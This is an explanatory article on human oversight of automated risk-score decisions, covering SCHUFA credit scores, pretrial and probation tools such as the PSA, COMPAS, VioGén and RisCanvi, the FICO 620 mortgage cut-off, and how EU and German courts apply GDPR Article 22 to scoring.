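# Human oversight of automated decisions: who decides when a person relies on a score

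## How a score becomes a decision about a person

Human oversight of automated decisions means placing a person between a computer system's output and a decision that affects somebody else. Much of the law and research on it concerns risk scores, which are numbers that estimate how likely someone is to fall behind on a loan, miss a court date or be arrested again, based on records of how similar people behaved. Banks use these scores to assess loan applications, judges see them at bail hearings, and probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise people. The law nearly always names a person or an institution as the decision-maker, but how much they decide after receiving the score varies a good deal. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as the decision.

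Most scored decisions follow the same route. An organisation collects data about a person, a model turns the data into an estimated probability, and the organisation expresses the probability as a score or a band such as "low risk". Somebody has already set a cut-off, the score at which the recommended or usual outcome changes. If the process includes a human step, it happens next, before the decision is signed.

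### A loan application in Germany

Suppose a woman in Germany applies to her bank for a loan. The bank must by law check her creditworthiness, and Commerzbank's notice to customers gives this duty as one reason for exchanging data with SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people: their current accounts, cards, loans, phone contracts, unpaid debts and addresses. It does not store income, assets, occupation or marital status, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide for the Spanish bank's German customers.

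On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a score built on roughly 250 data points with one built on twelve criteria. SCHUFA awards points for each criterion and adds them up on a scale from 100 to 999, where more points mean a lower estimated risk. The criteria are:

- payment defaults
- the age of the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card, the current address and the newest revolving credit line
- recent enquiries about accounts and cards, and recent enquiries from outside banking
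- instalment loans from the past year, the longest remaining term of any instalment loan, and whether the person has paid such loans off properly
- a real estate loan
- an identity check

Payment history affects the score most. SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person with no default on file and 100 to someone who has just settled one, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. While a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the enquiring company about the default. It also provides no score for minors or for people it has known for less than six months and who have no bank contract.

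A fictional applicant has never defaulted (264 points), has had a bank contract for ten years (49) and has lived at one address for ten (63). She has a verified identity (38), no recent enquiries about accounts or cards (117) and none from shops or phone companies (99). These criteria give her 630 points, and suppose the remaining ones bring her to 740. The point values come from SCHUFA's pages on bank contracts, account enquiries, non-bank enquiries and identity checks. If she then moves house, her score falls to 677, although her income and payment record have not changed. SCHUFA awards no points for an address less than seven months old because recent movers run into payment difficulties more often. Expatica, an information site for people living abroad, lists the lower limits of the score bands as 776, 709, 642 and 100, so the move takes her from the second band to the third.

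SCHUFA dropped percentages from the new score for clarity, but the points still represent a probability. SCHUFA assigns each person to a statistical group with similar past data and bases the estimate on how that group behaved. The estimate can be accurate for the group but very inaccurate for one of its members. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a set of complaints that Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) published in June, includes the case of a man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts whose score was 695. vzbv chose striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such results are. But this result can occur without any malfunction, because none of the twelve criteria covers savings.

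Another complaint came from a 22-year-old who felt that SCHUFA had given him a lower score because he was young. SCHUFA's list of criteria does not include age, as the company says in Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance magazine. But SCHUFA gives the full 81 points for a person's oldest credit card only if the card is at least 15 years old, and no 22-year-old has a card that old.

SCHUFA says that the company always decides, under its own guideline, and that a bank adds information about income and occupation that the bureau lacks. Each bank therefore sets its own cut-off, and two banks can treat a score of 677 differently. It is less clear who applies the guideline. BBVA checks the score when a customer joins and continues to use it to determine which credit products the customer qualifies for. The only people BBVA mentions in its description of this process are the fraud team, who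 review individual cases after a fraud alert. The company does decide in such a process, but this does not establish whether any employee looked at the application.

SCHUFA pictures a customer and a bank adviser discussing a score that both can see. They can do this only if the bank has switched to the new score. Otherwise, our applicant may know that her score is 740 while her bank looks at a different score. According to SCHUFA, around 25 percent of the companies that used the old industry scores have switched so far, and the transition runs until the end of 2028.

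### A bail hearing in the United States

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and under what conditions. Release is the constitutional norm. In many places the judge receives a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to consider. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that developed the PSA, tested hundreds of possible risk factors on 746,525 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions and kept nine.

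The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors: the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any prior sentence to incarceration. According to *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the tool, these factors produce three separate estimates: how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again for any offence, and to be arrested again for a violent one. A prior felony conviction, for example, adds one point to the new-arrest total, and a prior sentence to incarceration adds two. Court staff or software then convert the total to a scale from 1 to 6. For violent crime, the judge instead sees a flag if the defendant has at least four points,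 according to the same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

None of the nine factors concerns the strength of the evidence or the defendant's job, housing or family. Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines criminal history as adult history. The outcome "failure to appear" covers any missed court date, so a defendant who overslept counts the same as one who fled the state. A new arrest also counts as an outcome whether or not a conviction follows, but a crime that leads to no arrest does not.

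The Release Conditions Matrix is a grid that links combinations of scores to conditions of release. A local policy team draws it up, taking into account state law, local policy and available resources. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires that the matrix never include detention or financial conditions, and that the conditions be the least restrictive ones that help a person return to court and stay out of trouble. The *PSA Scoring App* can calculate the scores, look up the matrix and prepare the report for the judge.

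Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that the final decision "will always be made by a judge", who weighs the scores along with other information. But by then the policy team has already chosen the usual conditions for defendants with those scores, probably without knowing about the particular defendant.

### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial family of scales from Northpointe, now called equivant, and covers more than the PSA. The version for New York's probation service rates the risk of violence, recidivism and failure to appear on ten-point scales and assesses up to 19 areas of need. DPCA, the state's probation agency at the time, described it as primarily a supervision tool, though elsewhere judges see COMPAS scores before they pass sentence. None of the three risk scales measures how blameworthy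 a person is. Northpointe has kept the full calculation secret, so a defendant cannot add up the points as a SCHUFA customer can.

The ten steps are deciles, so a score of 1 puts a person in the lowest tenth of a comparison group and a 10 in the highest. For failure to appear, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) set the bands at 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 7 for medium and 8 to 10 for high, on the reasoning that 1 to 4 is clearly below average. "Low risk" therefore means lower risk than most of the comparison group, and the actual level of risk depends on the group.

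### What the cut-off adds

A score is an estimate that later events can show to be accurate or inaccurate. When an institution sets a cut-off, it chooses which errors to accept. With a strict cut-off, it refuses more people who would have repaid or stayed out of trouble, while with a lenient one it accepts more people who go on to default or reoffend. Better data can reduce both kinds of error, but the institution still has to decide how to trade one against the other.

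DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, checked the COMPAS recidivism scale against later arrests among people on probation. Each decile held about a tenth of the cases. Police rearrested 16.9 percent of the people in the low band, 32.7 percent in the medium band and 53.8 percent in the high band. The scale's AUC was 0.71, which means that if you pick one person who was later rearrested and one who was not, the first has the higher score about 71 percent of the time (counting ties as half). That is well above the 50 percent expected by chance but far below the 100 percent of a perfect ranking.

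Suppose 1,000 such people ask for lighter supervision, and a department refuses everyone who scores above a cut-off. Assume the usual split of 400 people in the low band, 300 in the medium and 300 in the high, and that the department's decisions don't change the rearrest rates DCJS found.

| Cut-off | Refused | Refused, later rearrested | Refused, not rearrested | Accepted, later rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
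| Refuse the high band only | 300 | 161 | 139 | 166 |
| Refuse the medium and high bands | 600 | 259 | 341 | 68 |

Both rows use the same model and the same individual scores, but 300 people who get lighter supervision under the first rule do not get it under the second. Of those 300, 98 are later arrested again and 202 are not. A department that prefers the second rule is treating one rearrest among people it accepted as at least about twice as bad as one needless refusal. It may have good reasons for that view, but the COMPAS scores do not provide them.

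If a needless refusal causes a loss of *R* and a mistaken acceptance causes a loss of *A*, refusing has the lower expected loss when the estimated risk is above *R* / (*R* + *A*). A lender that earns €500 when a customer repays a loan and loses €9,500 when the customer defaults therefore has a cut-off of 5 percent. A competitor that earns €1,000 and loses €9,000 has a cut-off of 10 percent. The first lender would refuse an applicant with an estimated risk of 7 percent, and the second would accept the same applicant. Neither lender's calculation includes the applicant's own loss from a refusal. At a bail hearing, people disagree about how to weigh days in jail against possible harm to a victim.

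Institutions change these cutoffs. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* puts a man with 35 points on the general scale at medium risk. *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, the bureau's list for a later version of its tool, puts 35 points at low risk. This is weaker evidence than the New York example because the new version may also count points differently, so the same man might no longer have 35.

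### Who takes part, and who decides

The score provider is the organisation that builds or calculates the score, such as SCHUFA, Northpointe, or the developers of the PSA. The score user is the bank or court that receives the score and makes the decision. The score user may have a reviewer, a person who looks at the individual case before the decision becomes final. At a bail hearing, the judge reviews the case and signs the decision. In a bank, an employee may check the file, but the bank issues the decision in its own name. The affected person is the applicant or defendant, who often deals only with the score user.

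The formal decision-maker is the person or body with legal authority to decide. The de facto decision-maker is whoever or whatever settles the outcome in practice. The two are the same when, for example, a judge reads the assessment, hears the defence and orders something the matrix did not suggest. Such a departure from the score or its recommendation is called an override. The two roles may differ when a loan officer has the authority to approve applications below the bank's cut-off but never does, because it is then hard to tell what the officer contributes to the decision. This creates a legal problem, since duties to explain, review and compensate usually fall on whoever made the decision.

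Two habits can make the score determine the outcome without anyone having planned it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, as when the loan officer trusts the score despite proof that the applicant has large savings. Rubber-stamping is approving the output without assessing it at all. The file may not show that either has happened, because a reviewer who weighed all the evidence and agreed with the score leaves the same signature as one who never opened the file.

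## How to tell whether the person or the score decides

A single case file rarely shows whether the reviewer or the score determined the outcome, but a large set of files can show more if the right records were kept. Researchers measure how often decisions agree with the score and how often reviewers override it, though these rates are the weakest evidence as well as the easiest to collect. They also check whether outcomes change sharply at the cut-off score, and compare the decisions people make with and without the score.

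### Agreement and overrides

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the score's recommendation, and the override rate is the share that depart from it. If both cover the same files, they add up to 100 percent, so "95 percent agreement" and "5 percent overrides" are the same finding.

Suppose loan officers approve or refuse 1,000 applications and agree with the score on 950. They might have reached most of those 950 decisions without the score, since an applicant with three unpaid debts would get a bad score and also look like a bad risk to an officer. To tell how often the score changed the decision, we need to know how many decisions would have matched it if the officers had never seen it.

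If the answer is 940, the score may have changed only 10 decisions. If it is 700, the score changed at least 250. These are minimums because changes toward the score's recommendation and changes away from it cancel out in the totals. For example, an officer who would have approved an applicant without the score might find her high score suspicious, look more closely and refuse her.

| Matches without seeing the score | Matches after seeing it | Decisions the score changed |
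|---|---|---|
| 950 | 950 | 0 to 100 |
| 940 | 950 | 10 to 110 |
| 700 | 950 | 250 to 350 |

Agreement can also be high just because one outcome is common. If the score recommends approval in 900 of the 1,000 files, an officer who approves everybody without looking at the score or the file agrees with it 900 times.

Regular overrides show that reviewers have real authority to depart from the score, but not that anyone assessed the remaining files or that the overrides were correct.

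### Deciding without the score

To find the missing number, an institution has to get its officers to decide without the score. It can ask them to write down a provisional decision before the score appears, so that every file has one decision from before the score and one from after. But because the officers know the score is coming, they may put little effort into the provisional decision, or stick to it later to look consistent.

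Another way is to calculate a score for every file but hide it from officers in a random half. If decisions match the score in 95 percent of the files where officers saw it and in 70 percent of the files where they did not, seeing it raised agreement by 25 percentage points. This is the net effect on the group. The institution can only estimate a range for how many decisions changed, because nobody decides the same file twice. Comparing the years before and after a tool arrived is easier but gives weaker evidence, because laws, staff and applicants also change. The same difficulties apply to studies of US judges.

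Even a well-run comparison of decisions made with and without a score can understate the score's influence. An officer who has used the score for ten years has learned what raises and lowers it, and may reproduce its results from memory when it is hidden.

### One-sided and two-sided reliance

An overall agreement rate also combines decisions about people above and below the cut-off. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and refuses all 300 that score below its cut-off. It approves 500 of the other 700 and refuses 200, for example because the applicants' income is too low. The decisions agree with the score in 800 files. The override rate of 20 percent suggests that the staff have kept a good deal of authority, even though all 200 overrides went against the applicant and nobody below the cut-off got a loan.

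The lender's reliance here is one-sided, because a low score ensures refusal but a high score does not ensure approval. Reliance can also be one-sided in the opposite direction, when a high score ensures approval and a low one leads to a review. It is two-sided when the score settles the outcome both above and below the cut-off. To tell these patterns apart, the lender has to calculate how often decisions match the score separately for each side of the cut-off. Here, they match 100 percent of the time below it and 71 percent above it. The difference matters in European law, where the Court of Justice asks whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

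The 100 percent figure still lacks a comparison, so it can't rule out that all 300 applicants were hopeless cases. That is unlikely for applicants who missed the cut-off by a point or two. They are almost the same as those who just reached it, so if the lender treats the two groups very differently, the cut-off is probably the reason.

### The 620 cut-off in US mortgage lending

Economists have used this idea to study American mortgages. US lenders commonly use FICO scores, which Fair Isaac designed to rank people by their risk of a missed payment or worse over the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800. The number of people at each score changes smoothly across the population, without a jump at 620. A researcher can therefore fit one curve to the loans below 620 and another to the loans above it, and measure the gap between the curves at 620.

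In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) studied more than one million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006, all sold to investors. Among loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income, the number jumped at a credit score of 620 by about 110 percent on average, ranging from 73 to 193 percent by year. Loans just above 620 also defaulted more often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues concluded that investors preferred scores of at least 620, and that lenders took less care with applicants whose loans they could easily sell.

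In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman accepted that there was a jump but disputed this explanation. Their data included both loans that lenders had kept and loans they had sold. Across 12.9 million loans from 2003 to 2007, all small enough to be bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, the number of loans rose by about 36 percent at a score of 620. The share of loans that lenders sold hardly changed at the cut-off, and if anything fell slightly. The jump was about 45 percent in 2008 and the first half of 2009, after the private market that was supposed to have caused it had collapsed.

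Bubb and Kaufman trace the cut-off to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review for scores above 660, a comprehensive one for scores between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one for scores below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Both companies continued to buy loans to people who scored below 620, which neither treated as a minimum at the time.

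Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation by showing that the jump shrank when Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that made loans harder to sell, and returned after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted the lending itself, and that the share of loans sold did not fall while they were in force. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still argue that selling loans affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation. For the mortgage market as a whole, the evidence for the lender guidelines seems stronger, because the jump also appears where the ease of selling a loan does not change.

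In both explanations, the cut-off originated outside the bank, which matters for the question of who decides. The lender formally made the decision and Fair Isaac supplied the score, but 620 mattered because of the companies and investors that bought the loans.

### What the jump shows about the reviewers

Neither study has data on applications or refusals, so we can't work out approval rates from the jump in loans. If equally many people apply at 619 and 620, a rise of 36 percent could mean that lenders approve 50 percent of applicants at 619 and 68 percent at 620, or 70 and 95 percent. Applicants can also cause part of a jump. Among government-backed loans from 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found unusually many with scores of exactly 620 or 660, possibly because some borrowers wait to apply until they reach the threshold.

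Still, lenders did not refuse everyone with a score of 619. In the sample of loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 1,530 borrowers had a score of 619, compared with 3,238 at 620.

The default rates are better evidence of what the reviewers did. In the main sample, about 23 percent of loans just below 620 defaulted within three years, and the rate just above 620 was 3.3 percentage points higher. If lenders had rejected a random share of the applicants below 620, the loans they made there should have defaulted about as often as those just above. The lower rate suggests that underwriters, who assess loan applications, found bad risks below 620 that nobody looked for above it. Some loan terms also changed at the cut-off, so the reviews may not explain the whole gap.

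This fits how the software worked. Most lenders used a program from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac that combined the FICO score with other data, such as the loan's size relative to the house's value. The programs had no "reject" recommendation. An "approve" usually ended the process. After a "refer", the lender could start a manual review, in which an underwriter asked about savings, unusual sources of income or a recent job loss, and sometimes met the applicant. This is one-sided reliance in the applicant's favour, at least where lenders carried out the review.

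Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to show why a lender might want such a rule. Suppose a review costs 2 cents per dollar lent and catches half of the applicants who would default, and a default loses the whole dollar. At a default risk of 4 percent, a review saves 2 cents on average, which equals its cost. More generally, if a review costs *c* per dollar lent and catches a share *s* of future defaulters, the lender should approve without review everyone whose risk is below *c*/*s*.

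The lender should also refuse applicants without a review if their chance of repaying is below (1 − *s* + *c*) / (*R* − *s*), where *R* is the amount a borrower who repays returns per dollar lent. With *R* at $1.20, that is a chance of about 74 percent, or a default risk of about 26 percent. So the score decides the outcome when the risk is below 4 percent or above 26 percent, and a person makes a difference only in between. Without reviewers, the lender would have to refuse everyone with a risk above about 17 percent. In this example, reviews give some applicants with a risk between 17 and 26 percent a chance at a loan they would not otherwise have.

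### After the minimum score

The rules at 620 have changed since these studies. Fannie Mae introduced a minimum score in 2008, then dropped it from 15 November 2025 for loans that go through its software, Desktop Underwriter. Freddie Mac made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

This change did not return the decision to a person. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the software instead applies a minimum threshold from the company's own risk model, and Fannie Mae expects a negligible effect on the number of approvals. If the jump at 620 disappeared from the data, that would not show that lenders rely less on automated assessments. A researcher would have to look for a jump at the new threshold, which depends on many factors besides the credit score.

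Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) still sets a minimum score for manually underwritten loans, with some exceptions: 620 for fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate loans. In the 1990s, borrowers with scores below 620 got loans through manual review. Today a borrower with a score of 600 has a better chance of qualifying through automated underwriting software, because a human underwriter usually cannot waive the minimum.

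### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers ask her questions and enter the answers, and the software assigns a risk level. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her occasionally, as AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house. Officers can raise the level by hand, but a 2014 study that AlgorithmWatch cites found that they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases.

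The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95 percent to the New York Times, in an article that The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The later figures may come from the 2014 study rather than from separate measurements.

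Eticas may be right that the decision "is being left to an algorithm", but the 95 percent alone does not show this. We would also need to know how often officers would have chosen the same level after asking the same questions without the software. The other 5 percent may still be a substantial amount of human judgement. Spain's interior ministry counts more than five million evaluations since 2007, and if the rate held for all of them, officers raised the level about 250,000 times.

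The audit also found that officers raise the level less often when they feel overworked, according to an Eticas text in the AI Incident Database. A woman's danger does not fall because the police station is busy, so some of their agreement with the score probably comes from a lack of time. The ministry objects that the audit rests on only 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article in the same database. That makes the evidence for the workload finding thin, but it does little to weaken the 95 percent figure, which officials themselves have given.

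The direction of the overrides also matters. If officers can only raise the risk level, the software sets the minimum protection a woman gets. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it alone, and the file counts as agreement with the software. The risk of relying on the software lies mainly in the low scores. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, VioGén had put 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. Those deaths raise serious doubts about the scores, but they do not show how often an officer saw a reason to raise the level and failed to do so.

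All of these override figures predate January 2025, when the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The Star, 2025). Officers may treat the new version differently.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner in Catalonia will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals make the final decision and need not accept the result, but that their evaluation seems to match it in "the great majority" of cases. This suggests that they rarely override the result, but "the great majority" is not a rate and is less precise than VioGén's 95 percent.

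Any override rate would also leave out prisoners without a score. Catalonia had 8,488 inmates in December 2024, of whom 6,805 had been evaluated, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. About two thirds of all inmates had the full version, which uses 43 risk factors, and the rest of those evaluated had a screening that uses ten. Professionals might well override the short version's result more often, so separate override rates for the two versions would be more useful.

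Agreement about the risk level is also only one stage of the process. The researcher Carlos Castillo Ocaranza calls RisCanvi the centrepiece of the process that leads to a petition for parole. A prison official might confirm a high risk level and still support the petition because of the prisoner's progress, or confirm a low one and oppose it. Measuring the tool's influence on release would require comparing its results with parole decisions.

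Castillo Ocaranza also says that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials are stricter when they judge without the tool but mostly agree with it once they have seen its result, it probably makes some of them more lenient. In that case, relying heavily on it would benefit some prisoners. This is only an inference, and confirming it would require comparing the same officials' judgments with and without the tool.

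RisCanvi has also changed. Since 2016 it has distinguished between types of reoffending, such as violence against other inmates and violence against oneself, according to Euronews (2024). Eticas audited the tool with data from 2015, while the Spanish firm Dribia used data from 2015 to 2020. An agreement rate from 2015 would measure how officials responded to a version no longer in use.

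## When European law treats the score as the decision

Under EU law, a credit score counts as a decision by the credit bureau if a bank relies on it heavily enough. The bureau then owes duties to the applicant, even though it has no contract with her. This follows from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and from the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA. German courts have since disagreed about how an applicant can prove that the bank relied on the score this heavily, because she usually can't see how it reached its decision.

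### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict whether they will pay their debts.

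There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller (the organisation responsible for processing the data), if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A controller may base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must provide further safeguards in either case.

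Article 22 uses the word "right", but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, it held that the prohibition applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it. A lender therefore needs an exception before it starts refusing people automatically, rather than waiting for objections from applicants, who may never learn that no employee looked at their files.

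### The refused loan

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score, 85.96 percent on its old scale, and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

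OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the matter to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The Wiesbaden judges asked the CJEU whether a bureau already makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. They gave the CJEU the factual premise that the score normally determines whether and how a company will contract with the person.

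### How the Court reached its answer

The CJEU first considered whether a score can be a decision. Under the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", so the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

The Court dealt with "solely automated" in a single paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The judges looked only at that calculation and did not ask whether the bank's own procedure was automated. A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore does not by itself take the score outside Article 22. What she does is relevant to the question of effect, because it is evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score.

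The Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Because the score played a determining role, the Court concluded that calculating it was itself a decision with a significant effect on the applicant.

This finding concerns only low scores, so relying on the score for only one outcome is enough to make it a decision, at least when that outcome is refusal. If a lender refuses everyone below its cut-off and reviews everyone above it, the bureau's score may count as a decision about those below and only as information about the rest.

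"In almost all cases" describes only how often the banks' decisions agreed with the score, and the banks might have refused many of these applicants without it. The CJEU did not investigate this because, in this procedure, the national court establishes the facts and the CJEU interprets EU law. The judgment settles what follows legally if a lender draws strongly on a score, but not whether German lenders generally do so.

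The Court supported its reading with two arguments about the purpose of Article 22, one of which concerns circumvention. If a bank calculates a score itself and refuses people automatically, Article 22 clearly covers the bank. If the bank buys the same score from a bureau, and the bureau's work counts as mere preparation, the rules on exceptions and safeguards do not apply to the automated part of the process, although it affects the applicant just as much.

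The other argument concerns a gap in legal protection. An applicant has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. SCHUFA knows the logic, but would not have to explain it if only the bank made a decision. The bank might then have to explain it, but generally can't, because it does not have the information. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA.

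The judgment still allows credit scoring, but a bureau needs one of the exceptions whenever its score counts as a decision. One possible basis for an exception was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which allows companies to use credit scores under certain conditions. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates how companies use a score and not how a bureau creates one. The CJEU added that a national law of this kind must also respect the GDPR's general principles and can't fix in advance the balance between the bureau's interests and the individual's.

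### Can later use turn a probability into a decision?

Suppose SCHUFA sends a score of 85.96 percent to two banks. One automatically refuses everyone who scores below 90, while the other weighs the score alongside income and savings. On the Court's reasoning, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but not in the second, even though it did the same thing in both and finished its calculation before either bank acted.

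Nathan Genicot raises this problem in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), though he welcomes the judgment. He adds a practical difficulty, which he credits to Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data. A bureau can do this correctly only if it knows beforehand what the recipient will do with the score, and banks, employers and insurers all use scores.

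It makes some sense for a score's status to depend on its later use, because two companies share one process and the Court had to work out which of them was responsible for the part that determines the outcome. The stronger objection is practical, since a company should be able to find out its duties before it acts.

A bureau can forbid its customers by contract to rely exclusively on the score, but such a clause still lets them rely on it strongly. A bank could comply by checking every applicant's income and still refuse almost everyone with a low score.

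Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. His proposal would give bureaus certainty, but European bureaus would also need an exception from Article 22 for every score, while the American rule only requires disclosure. Much of the difficulty arises because the GDPR ties its prohibition and its strongest right to an explanation to the same concept.

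### Decisions with several stages

Binns and Veale examined such cases before the judgment, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). They point out that many decisions pass through several stages, some automated and some human, and that a process can include plenty of human judgement even though some people's cases never receive any. It therefore makes little sense to describe a process as automated or not without specifying which people it is automated for.

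The SCHUFA judgment deals with a bureau and a bank, but it is little help when the bank feeds the bureau's score into its own model. Suppose a bank rates income and the bureau's score from 0 to 100, weights income at 70 percent and the score at 30 percent, and automatically refuses everyone whose total is below 60. An applicant with an income rating of 90 has 63 points from income alone and gets the loan whatever the bureau reports. An applicant with an income rating of 40 has 28 points, and even a perfect score brings her to only 58. The bureau's score can change the outcome only for people with income ratings from 43 to 85.

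The bank is making a solely automated decision about all of these people. It is unclear whether the bureau is making one too. For an applicant with an income rating of 60, the score alone determines the outcome, even though the bank's general reliance on it looks modest at 30 percent. The Wiesbaden finding was about what banks usually do, but an applicant in a German civil court has to address her own refusal.

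### What German courts asked applicants to prove

In April 2025 the regional court (Landgericht, or LG) in Bayreuth ruled largely in favour of an applicant on this point. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman who had asked several banks for consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000. All of them refused, some without giving a reason and some citing her poor score. The credit bureau replied that she had to prove, for each refusal, that the bank had based its decision on the score.

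The Bayreuth court instead presumed that the score had been decisive, because the bureau's customers pay for its services. The bureau could rebut this presumption, but it offered no evidence of how its customers decided. The court added that individual review of an application after a bad report would be very unusual in mass lending. For larger loans, it thought that even a good report might be just one of several factors.

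Payment alone is weak evidence, since a bank may well pay for information it treats as one factor among many. The argument from mass lending is stronger, because a manual review can easily cost more than a small loan earns. But this argument rests on the court's general experience rather than evidence from the banks.

To win, the applicant had to show that a bank had received a score and refused her a particular loan; a bad score alone was not enough. The judges went through the list of enquiries with her and left out those where the bureau had sent no score. They found that none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, because she had no contract with the bureau, section 31 was not a valid authorisation, and nobody had argued that she consented. The court remarked that the bureau can calculate as many scores as it likes, as long as it does not send one to a customer whose decision the score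 substantially affects.

Two appeal courts took a stricter view that summer, though in orders announcing that they intended to dismiss an appeal, not in final judgments. The higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Nuremberg issued its order in June, published as OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). The claimant had been unable to get an overdraft from one bank or a property loan from another. For the property loan, the bureau had sent no score, only the information that he had payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. The parties disputed whether it had sent a score for the overdraft, but that bank had received the same kind of information.

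The Nuremberg judges thought that a bank would normally refuse credit for those reasons alone. They accepted that people with bad scores often fail to get contracts, but did not think this showed that the score was the cause. In their view, income and assets matter more for most loans, and the bureau has no data on either. They also held that an effect is significant only if the contract concerns something relevant to a person's life and the person cannot get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms.

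In July the Munich appeal court dealt with a claimant who wanted to stop the bureau from scoring him automatically at all, but who had not described any specific refusal. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025) treats merely calculating a score as an internal matter with no effect outside the bureau. Even when the bureau passes the score on, the court required proof in each case that the recipient's decision depended on it. A mail-order company, for example, may respond to a bad score merely by asking for payment in advance.

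The Munich judges also doubted that scores decide most credit applications, since German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. That is what lenders should do, but a lender can follow the rule for everyone it accepts and still refuse low scorers before looking at their income. The court's point about known defaults is stronger, because a bank that can see someone failed to repay earlier loans may not need a score to refuse him.

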